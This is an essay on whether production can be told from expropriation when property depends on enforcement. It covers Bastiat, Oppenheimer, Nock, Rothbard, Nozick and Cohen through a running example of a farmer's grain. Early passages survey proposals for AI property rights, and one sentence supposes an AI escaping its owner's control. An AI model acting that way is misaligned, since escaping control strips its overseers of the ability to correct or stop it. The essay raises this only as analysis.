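# Production and expropriation: whether they can be separated when property rests on enforcement

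## Two ways of acquiring wealth, and the problem of enforcement

People can gain wealth by production, which means making something or exchanging with a willing partner, or by expropriation, which means taking what belongs to someone else without consent or return. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat called these production and plunder in *The Physiology of Plunder* (1848), and the German sociologist Franz Oppenheimer called them the economic means and the political means in *The State*. The division is easy to apply in most everyday cases, such as telling a baker's work from a burglar's theft. It gets hard when people disagree about who owned the thing in the first place, and harder when we consider that ownership itself depends on somebody's readiness to use force.

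Writers have used the division for very different purposes. Oppenheimer described the state as an organisation of the political means, and according to Libertarianism.org's *Oppenheimer, "The State"*, his analysis was the major inspiration for the American libertarian Albert Jay Nock. Bastiat used the division to defend open markets. He classed monopoly as a kind of plunder, along with war and slavery, because a monopolist brings force into what would otherwise be a negotiation. He considered trade restrictions a form of monopoly.

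Since 2025 several writers have applied this division to AI. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a very capable AI system that has to choose between buying and stealing zinc that humans own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, arguing that an AI with years of profitable trade ahead of it has a lot to lose from violence. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that own things would want the legal system to survive, and would worry that if expropriation became normal they might be next. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends legal entities for AI agents, partly so that courts can watch them acquire resources and, if necessary, confiscate the assets. All these proposals need a way to tell acceptable acquisition from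 dangerous acquisition.

### Thirty sacks of grain

A farmer grows 100 sacks of grain in a year and ends up with 70. The other 30 might leave his barn in any of these ways:

- A thief breaks in at night and carries them off.
- An armed band collects them after the harvest and promises to keep other raiders away.
- A state levies them as a tax and spends them on police.
- A landlord collects them as rent. He has a paper title to the field, which he inherited from his grandfather.

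The farmer loses the same amount each time, so the size of the transfer can't be why some of these cases count as expropriation. Nearly everyone would use the word for what the thief does, but few would use it for what the landlord does, at least before hearing how the grandfather acquired the field. People disagree about the tax, partly because some see no great difference between the state and the armed band.

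One possible test is the consent test, which depends on whether the farmer gave up the grain without force or fraud. This is close to Bastiat's definition of plunder as blocking free exchange "by force or fraud" in order to receive a service without rendering one. The title test depends on whether the grain belonged to the farmer. If he owed 30 sacks, whoever collected them got his due, even if the farmer was reluctant. The output test depends on whether the taker's activity adds to total wealth or only moves or destroys it, regardless of the farmer's will or ownership. Bastiat also thought that plunder always destroys part of the wealth it moves, but he presented this as a law about plunder rather than as part of its definition.

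The tests sort the four cases differently.

| Who takes the 30 sacks | Consent test | Title test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Expropriation | Expropriation | Expropriation |
| Armed band | Expropriation | Expropriation | Production, if the guarding is worth more than it costs |
| State | Expropriation, unless voting counts as consent | Not expropriation in law; disputed in morality | Production, on the same condition |
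| Landlord | Not expropriation, if the farmer signed the lease freely | Not expropriation in law; disputed in morality | Expropriation, if he does nothing but hold the deed |

To apply the output test to the band, suppose that with raiders about, the farmer would sow only half his field, since there is little point in growing grain for others to take. He would harvest 50 sacks. With the band on guard, he sows the whole field and harvests 100. If the band's men could have grown 20 sacks in the time they spend patrolling, their patrols add a net 30 sacks. The farmer keeps 70, when he would otherwise have had at most 50. The band is therefore a producer under this test, even though it took his grain at spearpoint.

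The arithmetic would be the same if the spearmen were police. Consent does not obviously separate the state from the band either. Bastiat accepted that people who tax themselves to pay for security are exchanging one service for another. But he noted that a private customer can decline a deal or go elsewhere, whereas with the state "we are always obliged to accept what it provides" and to pay the price it sets. He thought representative government ought to cure this in the long run, but admitted that so far it had not. The remaining difference is title, since the law gives the state, but not the band, a claim to the 30 sacks. However, the state makes the law. Oppenheimer was unimpressed by this difference. He mentioned the fable of the sheep who made a bear their king so that he would protect them from the wolves, and held that a state founded that way ends up the same in form and content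 as one founded by wolves.

The landlord's case is nearly the reverse. The farmer signed a lease, nobody threatened him with a spear, and any court will order him to pay. Yet if the landlord only holds the deed, the field would have yielded the same 100 sacks without him, and the rent transfers grain from the farmer to him. A defender of rent could answer that secure ownership gives somebody a reason to drain the field and mend the walls. That may well be right, but it credits the extra grain to the system of ownership, and this landlord may have done none of the work. The output test may therefore give different results for the landlord and for the system of ownership.

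### Property, title and force

Both the consent test and the title test use terms that need defining. Jeremy Waldron and James Penner, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised 2026), describe property in general as rules governing access to and control of things of value. Private property is the system that assigns particular things to particular people, to use as they please "to the exclusion of others", including others who need the things more. Property in this sense is centrally a right to exclude, though legal scholars disagree about how central that right is. Thomas Merrill, in *Property and the Right to Exclude*, holds that exclusion is more than just one of several essential ingredients. Smith (2014), in *The Thing About Exclusion*, replies that it is not the sine qua non of property and that the main features of property do not follow from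 it. The farmer's problem remains on either view, because owning the grain is worth little to him unless he may keep others off it. In the encyclopedia entry's original version, Waldron (2004) wrote that since private property shuts people out of resources that others own, one could as aptly call it "a system of unfreedom" as a system of freedom.

Enforcement is the use or threat of force, by a state or a private party, to make others respect a claim. The sheriff enforces claims, and so does the farmer when he sets a dog on an intruder. The band also enforces its own claim to the 30 sacks.

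A title is a recognized claim to own something, and the recognition can be legal or moral. A slave owner had legal title to human beings but no moral title. Bastiat's complaint in *The Law* that legislation had "converted plunder into a right" makes sense only if someone can have legal title without moral title. This can happen in the farmer's valley too, where a band that stays for a century and sets up courts will have legal title to its 30 sacks. The landlord's deed may also go back to a conqueror who drove off the previous farmers. Oppenheimer thought something like this had happened nearly everywhere, with a ruling class claiming the land in advance and keeping everyone else from settling it.

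The consent test needs an account of when pressure counts as force. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Threats are hard to tell from offers because both take the form "do this and I will do that, otherwise not." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that philosophers usually distinguish them by whether the proposal makes a person worse or better off than in some baseline situation. The band has made the farmer an offer if refusing means only that he faces the raiders alone, as he would have done anyway, but a threat if refusing means that the band burns his barn.

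But suppose the band has burned barns in this valley every autumn for twenty years. A promise to spare the farmer's barn for 30 sacks is then an offer, because it improves on what he can predict, but it is plainly a threat compared with how others ought to treat him. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this with a slave whose owner beats him regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Most people feel that the slave acts under coercion, but that conclusion requires judging the proposal against the moral baseline rather than the predictive one.

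Coercion in the moralised sense is pressure that violates someone's rights. In the descriptive sense, it is pressure on someone's options, whether or not it violates any rights. Michael Garnett, in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018), compares two pharmacists. One runs a private shop and sells an urgently needed medicine for a fair $50. The other holds a public post and must dispense the medicine free, but demands $50 for it. Both customers have little choice but to pay. Only the second seems entitled to the money back on the ground of coercion, because he already had a right to the medicine. Garnett accepts the moralised sense for judging wrongs of this kind. He also defends using the word for a person's subjection to someone else's will, which can make her life go worse even when nobody violates her rights.

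What the consent test can do depends on which sense of coercion it uses. The landlord tells the farmer to pay 30 sacks or leave. In the moralised sense, he coerces nobody if the field is rightfully his, but he may well be coercing the farmer if it isn't. We therefore have to settle who owns the field before we can say whether the farmer consented, which makes the consent test depend on the title test. In the descriptive sense, we can skip the question of ownership because the landlord restricts the farmer's options either way. But a baker who won't give away a loaf also restricts other people's options, so a consent test using this sense would classify most commerce as expropriation. The legal economist Robert Hale chose the descriptive sense deliberately in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), and insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

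### The problem in steps

1. To expropriate is to take what belongs to someone else.
2. What belongs to someone depends on which claims people uphold.
3. People uphold claims by force, or by the threat of it.
4. So force stands on both sides of the line: behind the farmer who keeps his grain as well as behind whoever takes it.

By definition, something can be stolen only if someone already owns it. This already matters for AI, since the zinc-seeking system in Thompson's model can steal only because the model starts with humans owning the zinc. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are themselves the property of the companies that make them, and that the law enforces the companies' decisions about them. Under those rules, an AI that escaped its owner's control would be taking company property, namely itself.

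For the second step, imagine that the village treats land as common and nobody honours deeds. A man who arrives with a deed and asks for 30 sacks then looks much like the armed band, except that he is unarmed. Some real societies lasted for millennia without private property in land or the other major resources of economic life, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's property entry.

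The third step has a long history, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion traces. Thomas Hobbes held that there is no property without a coercive power, since everyone has a right to everything. Immanuel Kant took the milder view that people can acquire things before there is a state, but hold them only provisionally until public law secures them. Most people surely respect their neighbours' property out of habit or mutual convenience and rarely think about enforcement, which makes force less visible in daily life. One could raise this as an objection, but habit and convenience help less when two people sincerely claim the same field and neither will give way.

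For example, a sheriff may keep thieves out of a farmer's barn all year, then evict the farmer for staying on and harvesting after the lease runs out. The farmer may have used no force against anyone. If force is the mark of expropriation, the eviction counts as expropriation. Restricting the definition to wrongful force avoids this result only if we can tell which force is wrongful without checking whose claim the sheriff backs.

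Whether anyone can do that depends on what "belongs" means in the second step. The step is close to a truism if the word means legal ownership, but many people, including Bastiat, reject it if the word means moral ownership. In *Selected Essays on Political Economy*, he wrote that property is "a providential fact, like the human person", and that the law does not create it. Someone who holds this view can accept that owners need force to protect what they have, but deny that force is any part of why it is theirs. On this view, a farmer who beats off a thief uses violence, as the thief does, but he uses it to defend something that was already his.

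The output test seems to avoid the dispute, since one can count sacks without knowing who owns them. But if a thief takes 30 sacks that the farmer would have left to rot, and sows them, the test does not count him as an expropriator, because he has added to total wealth.

The view that property comes before law is most persuasive about the grain, which the farmer sowed and cut himself. It is less persuasive about the field, which nobody made and which both the landlord and the farmer want. All 100 sacks of grain came from that field.

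## Bastiat and Oppenheimer: how the line was first drawn

Bastiat inherited the idea that some people produce wealth and others live off them. Liberty Fund's *Bastiat’s Theory of Class* (2016) traces it to three French writers he read in the 1820s and 1830s. The economist Jean-Baptiste Say separated productive from unproductive labour in his *Treatise of Political Economy* (1803). The lawyers and journalists Charles Comte and Charles Dunoyer then put everyone who created goods or services into a single industrious class, and Dunoyer built a theory of history on this classification.

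Say divided people by what their work yields, which is close to the output test. Bastiat cared more about how people acquired what they had, so on his view a pirate is a plunderer even if he works harder than a baker.

Bastiat developed the idea while campaigning against tariffs. In 1845 he wrote about an "oligarchy" of large landowners and manufacturers who kept out foreign goods and made consumers buy more expensive domestic ones. He planned a *History of Plunder* but died in December 1850, leaving only scattered essays and a list of chapters. One of those essays, *The Physiology of Plunder*, sets out the theory from the beginning.

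### Four kinds of plunder

Bastiat opens *The Physiology of Plunder* by saying that production and plunder are the only two ways to get a living. He does not discuss gifts, which look like a third way because the recipient gives nothing back and forces nobody. He expects readers to object that plunder is a local accident, which courts and moralists can handle and economists can ignore, and he replies that it is far too common for that. He adds that people who live by plunder for long enough write laws that permit it and a moral code that glorifies it, as when a nation is honored for conquest even though a lone thief is sent to prison.

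Bastiat names four main forms of plunder. In war, the plunderer waits until someone has produced something and then takes it by violence. In slavery, he takes the producer instead, and keeps whatever the producer makes from then on. If Bastiat is right that both destroy wealth, all three tests condemn both, so he doesn't have to choose between the tests in these cases.

Theocracy, his third form, works by fraud. Priests collect food, clothing and influence from believers, and offer "fictitious services" in exchange, such as opening the gates of heaven. A believer may hand over his grain gladly, but under the consent test Bastiat still counts this as plunder because the priest has deceived him. He does not object to sincere priests, and suggests they can be roughly told from impostors by whether they serve the religion or use it to become rich and powerful.

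The fourth form, monopoly, is harder to classify. Suppose that a Belgian weaver would sell a Paris tailor a bolt of cloth for 10 francs, that a French mill charges 14, and that the government bans Belgian cloth. The tailor buys from the French mill for 14 francs, and nobody threatens him or lies to him. Bastiat admits that exchange of "service for service" continues under monopoly, but he considers it plunder because it involves force, used here by the customs officers who turn the Belgian back at the border. On his account, 10 of the 14 francs pay for a service and the other 4 are plunder.

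The consent test doesn't settle this case by itself. The tailor agreed to the price, but only because the officers had removed a better offer. To say that he lost 4 francs by force, we have to compare his position with one in which he could trade with the Belgian, and believe he was entitled to that position. Bastiat believed he was, since he considered the freedom to exchange as much a person's own as his coat. Someone who thinks a nation may decide who sells in its markets would choose a different baseline and see no plunder.

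In July 1848 Bastiat tried a definition that fits monopoly better. *Property and Plunder* defines plunder as using force or guile to change the equivalent value of services in one's own favour. This directly covers the tailor's extra 4 francs, but applying it requires some way of knowing what the equivalent value would have been. That is fairly easy when a Belgian seller's prices are available at the border for comparison, and much harder in other cases.

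Bastiat explains in one sentence how monopolies arise. Sellers earn more when their services are scarce, so they ask for a law that keeps competitors out or, if their trade depends on some indispensable means of production, for exclusive legal possession of it. He chose to say little more about this in the essay, and he treated so-called natural monopolies separately in *Economic Harmonies*. But a field is an indispensable means of production for a farmer, and a title deed gives exclusive possession of it, so Oppenheimer's later case against landlords could start from Bastiat's remark about exclusive possession.

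Bastiat thought each of the four forms also destroys wealth in its own way. War annihilates things of value, slavery paralyses people's abilities, theocracy diverts their energy to childish or harmful ends, and much of what a monopolist takes is lost before it reaches him. Bastiat gave no figures for these losses, but he considered them good news because they meant plunderers would eventually do worse than if they had been honest. His main example was Caribbean sugar. He argued that free workers would keep finding cheaper ways to grow it, and slaves would become less and less profitable to their masters. He thought slavery in America would have collapsed long before if European laws hadn't kept the price of sugar high.

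This optimism depends on who bears the loss. A thief who takes 30 sacks and spoils 10 on the road is still 20 sacks ahead, and the farmer bears all the waste. Two years later, in *The Law*, Bastiat gave a less hopeful account that does not depend on total wealth. He argued that people plunder wherever it is easier than work, and stop when it becomes harder or more dangerous. He therefore used the output test only to predict how plunder ends.

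### How to recognise legal plunder

Bastiat wrote *The Law* in June 1850, when he was worried about socialists as well as protectionists. He starts by claiming that people stay alive by applying their faculties to the things around them and making those things their own. Property comes from this activity, so it exists before any legislator. Each person may defend his property by force, and several people may join together to do it more regularly. Bastiat thinks law is only this organised self-defence, so a vote can't give a group a right that none of its members had alone.

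He then gives a test for legal plunder in two parts:

- See whether the law takes from some people what belongs to them and gives it to others to whom it does not belong.
- See whether the law benefits one citizen at the expense of others by an act that a citizen could not carry out himself without committing a crime.

Bastiat's first test is the title test, almost word for word. His second is more original. If a French mill owner posted armed men at the border to turn back Belgian cloth, the police would arrest him, so Bastiat inferred that he should not be able to get the same result by lobbying for a ban. He therefore counted tariffs, subsidies, progressive taxation, free education and public assistance, among other things, as legal plunder, although he accepted taxes that pay for common security.

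Anyone can apply the second part of the test with a copy of the penal code, but the penal code is also law. In a country where slavery is legal, a private citizen who keeps a slave commits no crime, so a law that returns runaways to their masters would pass the test. Bastiat did not want that result, since he called slavery a violation of the rights of the person. He must have used "crime" to mean a violation of rights that people have before there is any code. We then need to know what those rights are, including who owns what, which returns us to the first part of the test.

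His formal definition in the same essay has a similar difficulty. Under it, plunder occurs when wealth passes by force or fraud, without consent or compensation, from the person who acquired it to someone who did not create it. This relies on title as well as consent, but "acquired" is too loose to establish title, since a thief has also acquired his loot in some sense. Bastiat bases title on labour in an essay on property and law in *Selected Essays on Political Economy*, where he defines property as the worker's right to the value he has created and regrets that the word makes people think of land. This definition covers the farmer's grain but, again, not the field.

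Bastiat was more persuasive about politics. Once legislators may take from some citizens and give to others, every class has a reason to want control of the legislature, either to protect itself or to take from others. He saw three possibilities: the few plunder the many, everyone plunders everyone else, or nobody plunders anybody. He thought the United States came closest to the third, with two exceptions, slavery and tariffs. He warned that these might break up the Union, which did split within eleven years, chiefly over slavery.

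### Oppenheimer's two means

Oppenheimer was a Berlin physician who took up economics after seeing how his working-class patients lived. His best-known book, *The State*, published in German in 1908 and in English in 1914, begins from the same choice as Bastiat: people who need food, clothing and housing can get them by work or by robbery (Oppenheimer 1914). Warriors had long practised robbery as the most respected of occupations, but the word made his readers think of the penitentiary, so he chose drier terms. The economic means is one's own labour and its equivalent exchange for the labour of others, while the political means is the unrequited appropriation of the labour of others.

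These definitions are less similar to Bastiat's than they look. "Equivalent" suggests that a sale both sides agree to may still not count as economic if one of them gets much less than he gives. "Unrequited" replaces "forcible", which Oppenheimer had used a few lines earlier, so someone who receives other people's labour and gives nothing back is using the political means even if he has never threatened anybody. Oppenheimer may not have intended much by the change, but his account of capitalism depends on it.

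Oppenheimer saw the state as an organisation of the political means, so he reasoned that it could not arise until people had produced something worth taking. Hunters stored very little and had no use for captives. Early peasants could take from one another only what they already had, and stolen grain soon rotted. He reports that peasants in central Africa had to turn their surplus into beer to save it. Herdsmen had reason to keep captives alive, because a big herd needs more workers than one family can supply. They were also mobile, disciplined and used to fighting, unlike the peasants they attacked.

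The first herdsmen raided, killed and moved on. Later ones realised that the peasants they killed could grow no more crops. Oppenheimer compares this to the step from the bear to the bee-keeper, who leaves the bees enough to live on. George H. Smith, in *Oppenheimer, Franz (1864-1943)*, summarises what followed. The peasants paid regular tribute, and the two groups came to share one territory. The rulers then claimed the sole right to settle disputes, and finally developed a system of law as the population acquired a sense of nationhood.

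Oppenheimer believed that every state had begun this way. He listed waves of conquerors in Mesopotamia, Egypt, Greece, Gaul, Britain and elsewhere, but his main argument was arithmetical.

Nobody accepts low wages, he argued, while he can take up a free plot and keep the whole crop. A class of people who own nothing can therefore exist only when others have occupied all the fertile land. In the usual story this happened peacefully, as thrifty and clever families got ahead of wasteful ones. Oppenheimer estimated that a peasant family could live comfortably on about 7.5 hectares. Germany had 34 million hectares of farmland and 17 million people who lived by farming, which comes to 10 hectares for a family of five. So even Germany had not run out of land. Doing the same sum for the whole world, he found that every family could have a plot and leave about two thirds of the land free. (The English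 edition gives the total as 73.2 billion hectares, which is more than the entire surface of the planet, but the two thirds comes out roughly right if we move the decimal point one place.)

Oppenheimer concluded that if there is land to spare and people still can't get any, a ruling class must have claimed it in advance, and that only conquest could have put such a class in power.

The first of these conclusions is better supported than the second. His figures suggest that the scarcity was legal rather than natural, although an average doesn't account for the quality of the soil. But they can't show how the owners got their titles. A government not founded by conquest could also have granted a few favourites more land than they could farm.

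Critics found societies that had leaders and governments but no classes. In his preface of 1922, Oppenheimer accepted their facts but answered that these societies were not states, since he used the word only for the domination of one class over others. This definition protects his theory from most counterexamples, but we learn less from it about governments in general. He still made the historical claim that class rule never grew out of peaceful inequality. He conceded that herdsmen could become quite unequal without any fighting, and cited the Lapps of Norway, among whom a family with 100 reindeer had to serve one with 1,000. He thought that such gaps closed again as heirs divided the herds and luck changed.

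### How closed land turns profit into tribute

Oppenheimer thought that the political means had created a large part of existing property, though the two definitions alone might suggest that he was defending that property against the tax collector. Bastiat had described feudal rights as a crude monopoly that depended on force and fell when the force failed. Oppenheimer thought that the most important part, the great estates, had never fallen.

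Oppenheimer traces large estates to a time when land was plentiful and almost worthless without people on it. Anyone could take what he could cultivate. Princes took more because they had slaves to settle there, and slaves could not hold land in their own names. The slaves' produce supported armed followers, who captured more slaves, who needed more land. Rulers eventually freed the peasants but let the owners keep the estates. Large landed property therefore survived as "the last stronghold of the political means", disguised as an ordinary economic right.

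The estates affect people who have never set foot on one. Oppenheimer's mechanism runs as follows:

1. Large owners hold far more land than they could work themselves, so a labourer who wants his own farm can't get one.
2. He works on an estate for a bare living. Once the law allows him to move, he leaves for the town or emigrates.
3. So many others do the same that two workers run after every employer.
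4. Town wages sink towards what an estate labourer earns, since that is what the newcomers have left behind.
5. Employers sell the product at its full value, pay the low wage and keep the difference.

Suppose a worker could earn the equivalent of 100 sacks of grain a year on his own land, but only 60 on an estate. A mill owner has to offer about 100 sacks to attract workers if land is open to everyone, but only 60 or slightly more if it is closed. If each worker's output is worth 100 sacks, closed land gains the owner up to 40 per worker. Oppenheimer counts all of this gain as tribute, even though the owner has conquered nobody and may dislike the landlords himself.

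The mill passes the consent test because the worker signed his contract without any threat from the owner. Oppenheimer's complaint is indirectly about title. The bargain is unequal because other people hold land to which, in his view, they have no good moral title.

*Franz Oppenheimer's Economic Ideas* (1944), a critical but admiring obituary by the economist Eduard Heimann, explains why Oppenheimer called himself a liberal socialist. He was a socialist because he regarded profit as the gain from exploitation, and a liberal because he believed that a genuinely free market would be harmonious. He called capitalism the "bastard of serfdom and liberty". Karl Marx had argued that workers are exploited even when they receive the full market value of their labour power, whereas Oppenheimer held that monopoly keeps wages below their proper value. His cure was to remove the land monopoly and keep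 the market, after which two employers would compete for every worker.

He expected this to happen without a revolution. Emigration would raise the wages that estates had to pay, while cheap grain from overseas would lower the price of what they sold, until rent disappeared. He thought Germany had come close to such an economy between about 1000 and 1400, and that Utah and New Zealand were close to it in his own day because their laws favoured small and medium-sized farms. More than a century later, New Zealand still has employers, wages and profits. Oppenheimer might have answered that it trades with countries where the monopoly survived, but the example gives his theory little support.

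### Heimann's objections

One of Heimann's objections is that a modern farmer needs considerable capital as well as land, so a labourer with no savings might stay in town even if land were free. This weakens the first step in the argument that open land raises wages, which is that labourers can leave to farm it.

Heimann also doubts that rent would vanish in a society with free land. Oppenheimer had argued that inheritance would remove it. If a normal farm yields an income of 10 and a fertile one yields 11, two heirs will divide the fertile one and work it harder. Because of diminishing returns, their combined income might rise to 20 but not to 22, so each would earn the normal 10. Heimann replies that a farmer who can choose would rather keep a larger fertile farm, work it less intensively and enjoy the rent. Marriages may also rejoin land that inheritance has divided.

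A more damaging objection, which Heimann credits to the economist Siegfried Budge, concerns competition between employers. A mill owner who gains 40 sacks on each worker has good reason to offer a rival's workers 65 sacks, and the rival can offer 70. If profit is only a surplus over real costs, this bidding should eliminate it. Oppenheimer could reply that employers don't need to bid while more workers keep arriving from the estates. That may be right during heavy migration, and he did expect profit to end when the migration did. But his account then explains one phase of capitalism, and it is less clear that it explains profit in places where the countryside emptied long ago.

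Heimann considers a further problem insoluble. Imagine two mills with ten workers each, where one has machinery worth 1,000 sacks and the other has machinery worth 10,000. If profit comes only from underpaying workers, both earn 400 sacks, a return of 40% for the first owner and 4% for the second. Owners will move their capital out of the second kind of business until the returns are equal. This raises the price of goods made with a lot of machinery and lowers the price of the rest. Each class's real gain or loss now depends on what it buys. Workers recover part of their lost wages if they mostly buy goods whose prices fell, but lose more if they mostly buy goods whose prices rose. Heimann argues that the theory could hold only if capitalists and workers bought the two kinds of goods in equal proportion, which nobody had shown. He concludes that we have to recognise capital as a cost in its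 own right.

If he is right, some of the 40 sacks in the earlier example pay for the mill, so we can no longer classify all profit under the political means. The remaining sacks may be tribute, but neither Oppenheimer nor Heimann offers a way to measure it.

Heimann nevertheless accepts Oppenheimer's central causal claim that monopoly in land drives people into the towns, where the larger supply of workers lowers wages and raises profits. He calls this compatible with "any theory worthy of the name". He also acknowledges the limits of his own criticism. Malthus and Ricardo blamed low wages on natural scarcity, Marx on bourgeois property and Oppenheimer on feudal property, and Heimann does not think that reasoning alone can decide between them.

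### Nock brings the terms to America

Roderick Long credits the journalist Albert Jay Nock with bringing Oppenheimer's view of the state to American readers. Nock (1923), in *The State*, a series of articles for his magazine *The Freeman*, paraphrases Oppenheimer's opening pages and adds American cases, including tariffs and the private monopoly of natural resources such as anthracite coal. If a ton of coal would sell for 8 dollars under competition, and the mine owners charge 11 by limiting output, Nock counts the extra 3 dollars as robbery under sanction of law, the same calculation as for the tailor's cloth. He calls such privileges delegated powers of taxation because the state lets private people collect the extra charge.

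Nock's main addition, in *Our Enemy, the State* (1935), was to distinguish two monopolies that a landowner gets from the state, one of use-value and one of economic rent. The first lets him keep trespassers out and enjoy whatever his labour adds to the land. The second lets him collect the value that arises only because other people want the same spot. English noblemen who received the Carolinas from Charles II could earn no rent there until a working population arrived. Dutch settlers bought Manhattan for 24 dollars' worth of trinkets, and later landowners there grew enormously rich as people crowded in. Nock remarks that Trinity Church's land in New York would earn just as much rent if its holders had never worked on it.

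Nock's Manhattan example shows how far he had moved from the conquest theory. The Dutch bought the island, on whatever terms, yet Nock still objects to the rent because the holders did nothing to create the value. This objection is close to the output test and does not depend on how the first owner got the land. It applies as much to a small plot in a city centre as to a Prussian estate, whereas Oppenheimer's argument was about estates so large that they closed off the countryside.

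Here Nock was following the American political economist Henry George, who wanted to tax away the whole value of unimproved land and abolish all other taxes. Schwartz reports in *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* that Nock thought this the best remedy available. His one worry was that the tax would raise too much money, and he wanted local authorities to handle the revenue so that it would not strengthen the federal state. Nock used "government" for an organisation that only protects people's freedom and security, and "the State" for one that lets some people live off others, so he did not regard all public authority as robbery.

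Bastiat, Oppenheimer and Nock would all call the thief in the farmer's valley an expropriator, but they would judge the landlord's rent of 30 sacks differently. By Bastiat's definition in *The Law*, the rent is not plunder, because the farmer agreed to it and gets the use of the field in return. Bastiat might still condemn it if the landlord's grandfather had seized the field, though he gives no rule for how far back to look. Oppenheimer would ask whether the valley's landlords hold so much of the land that the farmer has nowhere else to go. Nock would accept the part of the rent that pays for drains and walls and object to the rest.

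Later libertarians mostly kept Oppenheimer's distinction between the economic and political means but dropped the objection to landlords. The Mises Institute's *Don't Knock Nock* recounts how Nock's follower Frank Chodorov passed Nock's ideas on to the economist Murray Rothbard. Rothbard used Oppenheimer's account of the state but rejected George's views on land ownership and rent.

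## The libertarian view: property comes before the state

Rothbard adopted Oppenheimer's two means, but in his review *Oppenheimer, “The State”* he described the economic means as production and voluntary exchange, whereas Oppenheimer had required the exchange to be equivalent. Under Rothbard's definition, the mill worker who accepts 60 sacks because he can't get land of his own is no longer a victim, since he agreed to the bargain.

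Rothbard kept the conquest theory of the state almost intact. He thought later anthropology had corrected only a detail, namely that many states began when a central village conquered neighbouring villages of its own tribe. But anyone who calls the state a robber has to explain what people own before there is a state. Rothbard and Nozick gave explanations that agree in outline:

1. Each person owns his or her own body and labour.
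2. Someone who puts an unowned thing to use comes to own it.
3. A title passes to another person only when the owner consents, as in a sale or a gift.
4. Force that protects such a title is defence, and force against it is aggression.

Suppose the farmer's valley was empty when he arrived and he cleared his field himself. Libertarians say the grain is his because of how he acquired the land and grew the crop, all of which happened before anyone used force. A thief who takes 30 sacks is therefore an aggressor, and the farmer may use force to get them back or hire a sheriff to do it. On this view, the sheriff enforces a property right that already exists, so the farmer still has a claim to the grain even if the thief is never caught.

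The libertarian view is the strongest case for a clear distinction between production and expropriation. Under this view, we apply the title test first and then the consent test. We never need the output test, so the armed band expropriates the farmer even if its patrols double his harvest.

### How a field gets its first owner

Most of the difficulty is in the second claim. Bastiat's appeal to labour explained why the farmer owns the grain but not why anyone owns the field. Rothbard (1957) tried to explain land ownership in *The Single Tax*, arguing against the followers of Henry George, who accepted that people own what they make but held that land belongs to everyone. He replied that a producer needs somewhere to stand and materials to transform as well as labour, so a man who can't own land can't own his crop either. Rothbard also found it hard to see why a newborn baby in Pakistan should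 have a claim to land in Iowa that somebody has just turned into a wheat field.

However, tenant farmers own their crops without owning their fields, so it seems that owning a crop requires only permission to use the land. Rothbard could answer that on empty land there is nobody to ask. That gives the pioneer a right to farm and keep what he grows, which is much less than a right to hold the field forever, leave it idle or charge others rent. Rothbard's other argument, that a pioneer's clearing and fencing become inseparable from the soil, is more persuasive, but it covers only land that somebody has improved. In *Is All Freedom Equal?*, Friedman argues on the libertarian side but treats land separately because nobody created it. He thinks it raises problems for libertarians that man-made goods do not.

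Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also doubted that mixing labour with a thing could explain ownership. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars owns the plot or the whole planet, and whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea acquires the sea or just wastes the juice. Even if people deserve the value they add, this suggests that a man who drains a marshy field and raises its yield from 20 sacks to 100 should own 80 sacks' worth, not the entire field. Nozick thought nobody had yet devised a workable system of property in added value.

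He therefore looked at how an appropriation affects everyone else. John Locke had required a person who takes something from the commons to leave "enough and as good" for others. This condition, the Lockean proviso, seems to rule out all property in land. If a valley has three fields and Ann, Ben and Carla take one each, Dan arrives to find none left. Carla's claim broke the proviso because it left Dan without a field. But if Carla could not rightfully take hers, then Ben's claim broke the proviso too, because it left Carla with no field she could rightfully claim. The same reasoning then applies to Ann's claim.

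Nozick stops this regress by separating two losses. Dan has lost the chance to acquire a field, and he has also lost the freedom to use land that was once open to everyone. Nozick's weaker version of the proviso counts only the second loss and lets owners compensate for it. To argue that people like Dan end up no worse off, Nozick cites the usual economic advantages of private property. For example, it tends to put land in the hands of people who use it well, and it gives an unpopular man more than one possible employer. Nozick does not claim that these benefits justify property by themselves.

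The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose Dan could have gathered the equivalent of 10 sacks a year in the open valley, and he now earns 60 working for Ann. He has gained 50 compared with the open valley. Oppenheimer would instead compare Dan's earnings with the 100 sacks Dan could grow on a field of his own, and by that measure Dan has lost 40. Nozick admitted that the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it, but he expected a free market never to violate the proviso in practice. He could be confident of this only because he had chosen something close to the lower baseline.

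In rare cases the proviso limits what an owner may do. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and an owner may not do so if all the other water holes dry up through no fault of his. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell except on his own terms, because he has not deprived anyone of the ingredients. Nozick insists that the limit on the water hole is part of the title from the beginning, not an exception for emergencies. This keeps the theory consistent, but it also means that we can't always tell what someone owns from the history of his own dealings, because the answer may depend on whether his neighbours' wells still have water.

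Eric Mack, in an anniversary essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also concedes that what counts as first acquiring a field, a seam of ore or a hunted animal will probably depend on local conventions. He holds that the right to keep what one has acquired under those conventions is not itself conventional. But suppose one village recognises a claim as soon as a settler builds a fence, while the next requires three harvests. A settler who has only built a fence would own his field in the first village but not in the second. So what belongs to a person depends partly on which claims people uphold, even if they are not free to ignore claims altogether.

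### Cohen's circle

Libertarians often argue for property rights on the ground that they protect freedom. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that property also restricts freedom. *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* (Dominiak 2018) discusses his example of two farmers. Fred owns land across which Victor has a right of way. Giles owns similar land, which William crosses only because Giles doesn't mind. Both farmers put up fences that nobody can climb. Nozick's view implies that Fred forces Victor to take another route but Giles does not force William, because only Fred exceeded his rights. Cohen thought this was obviously false, since William has to walk round just as Victor does.

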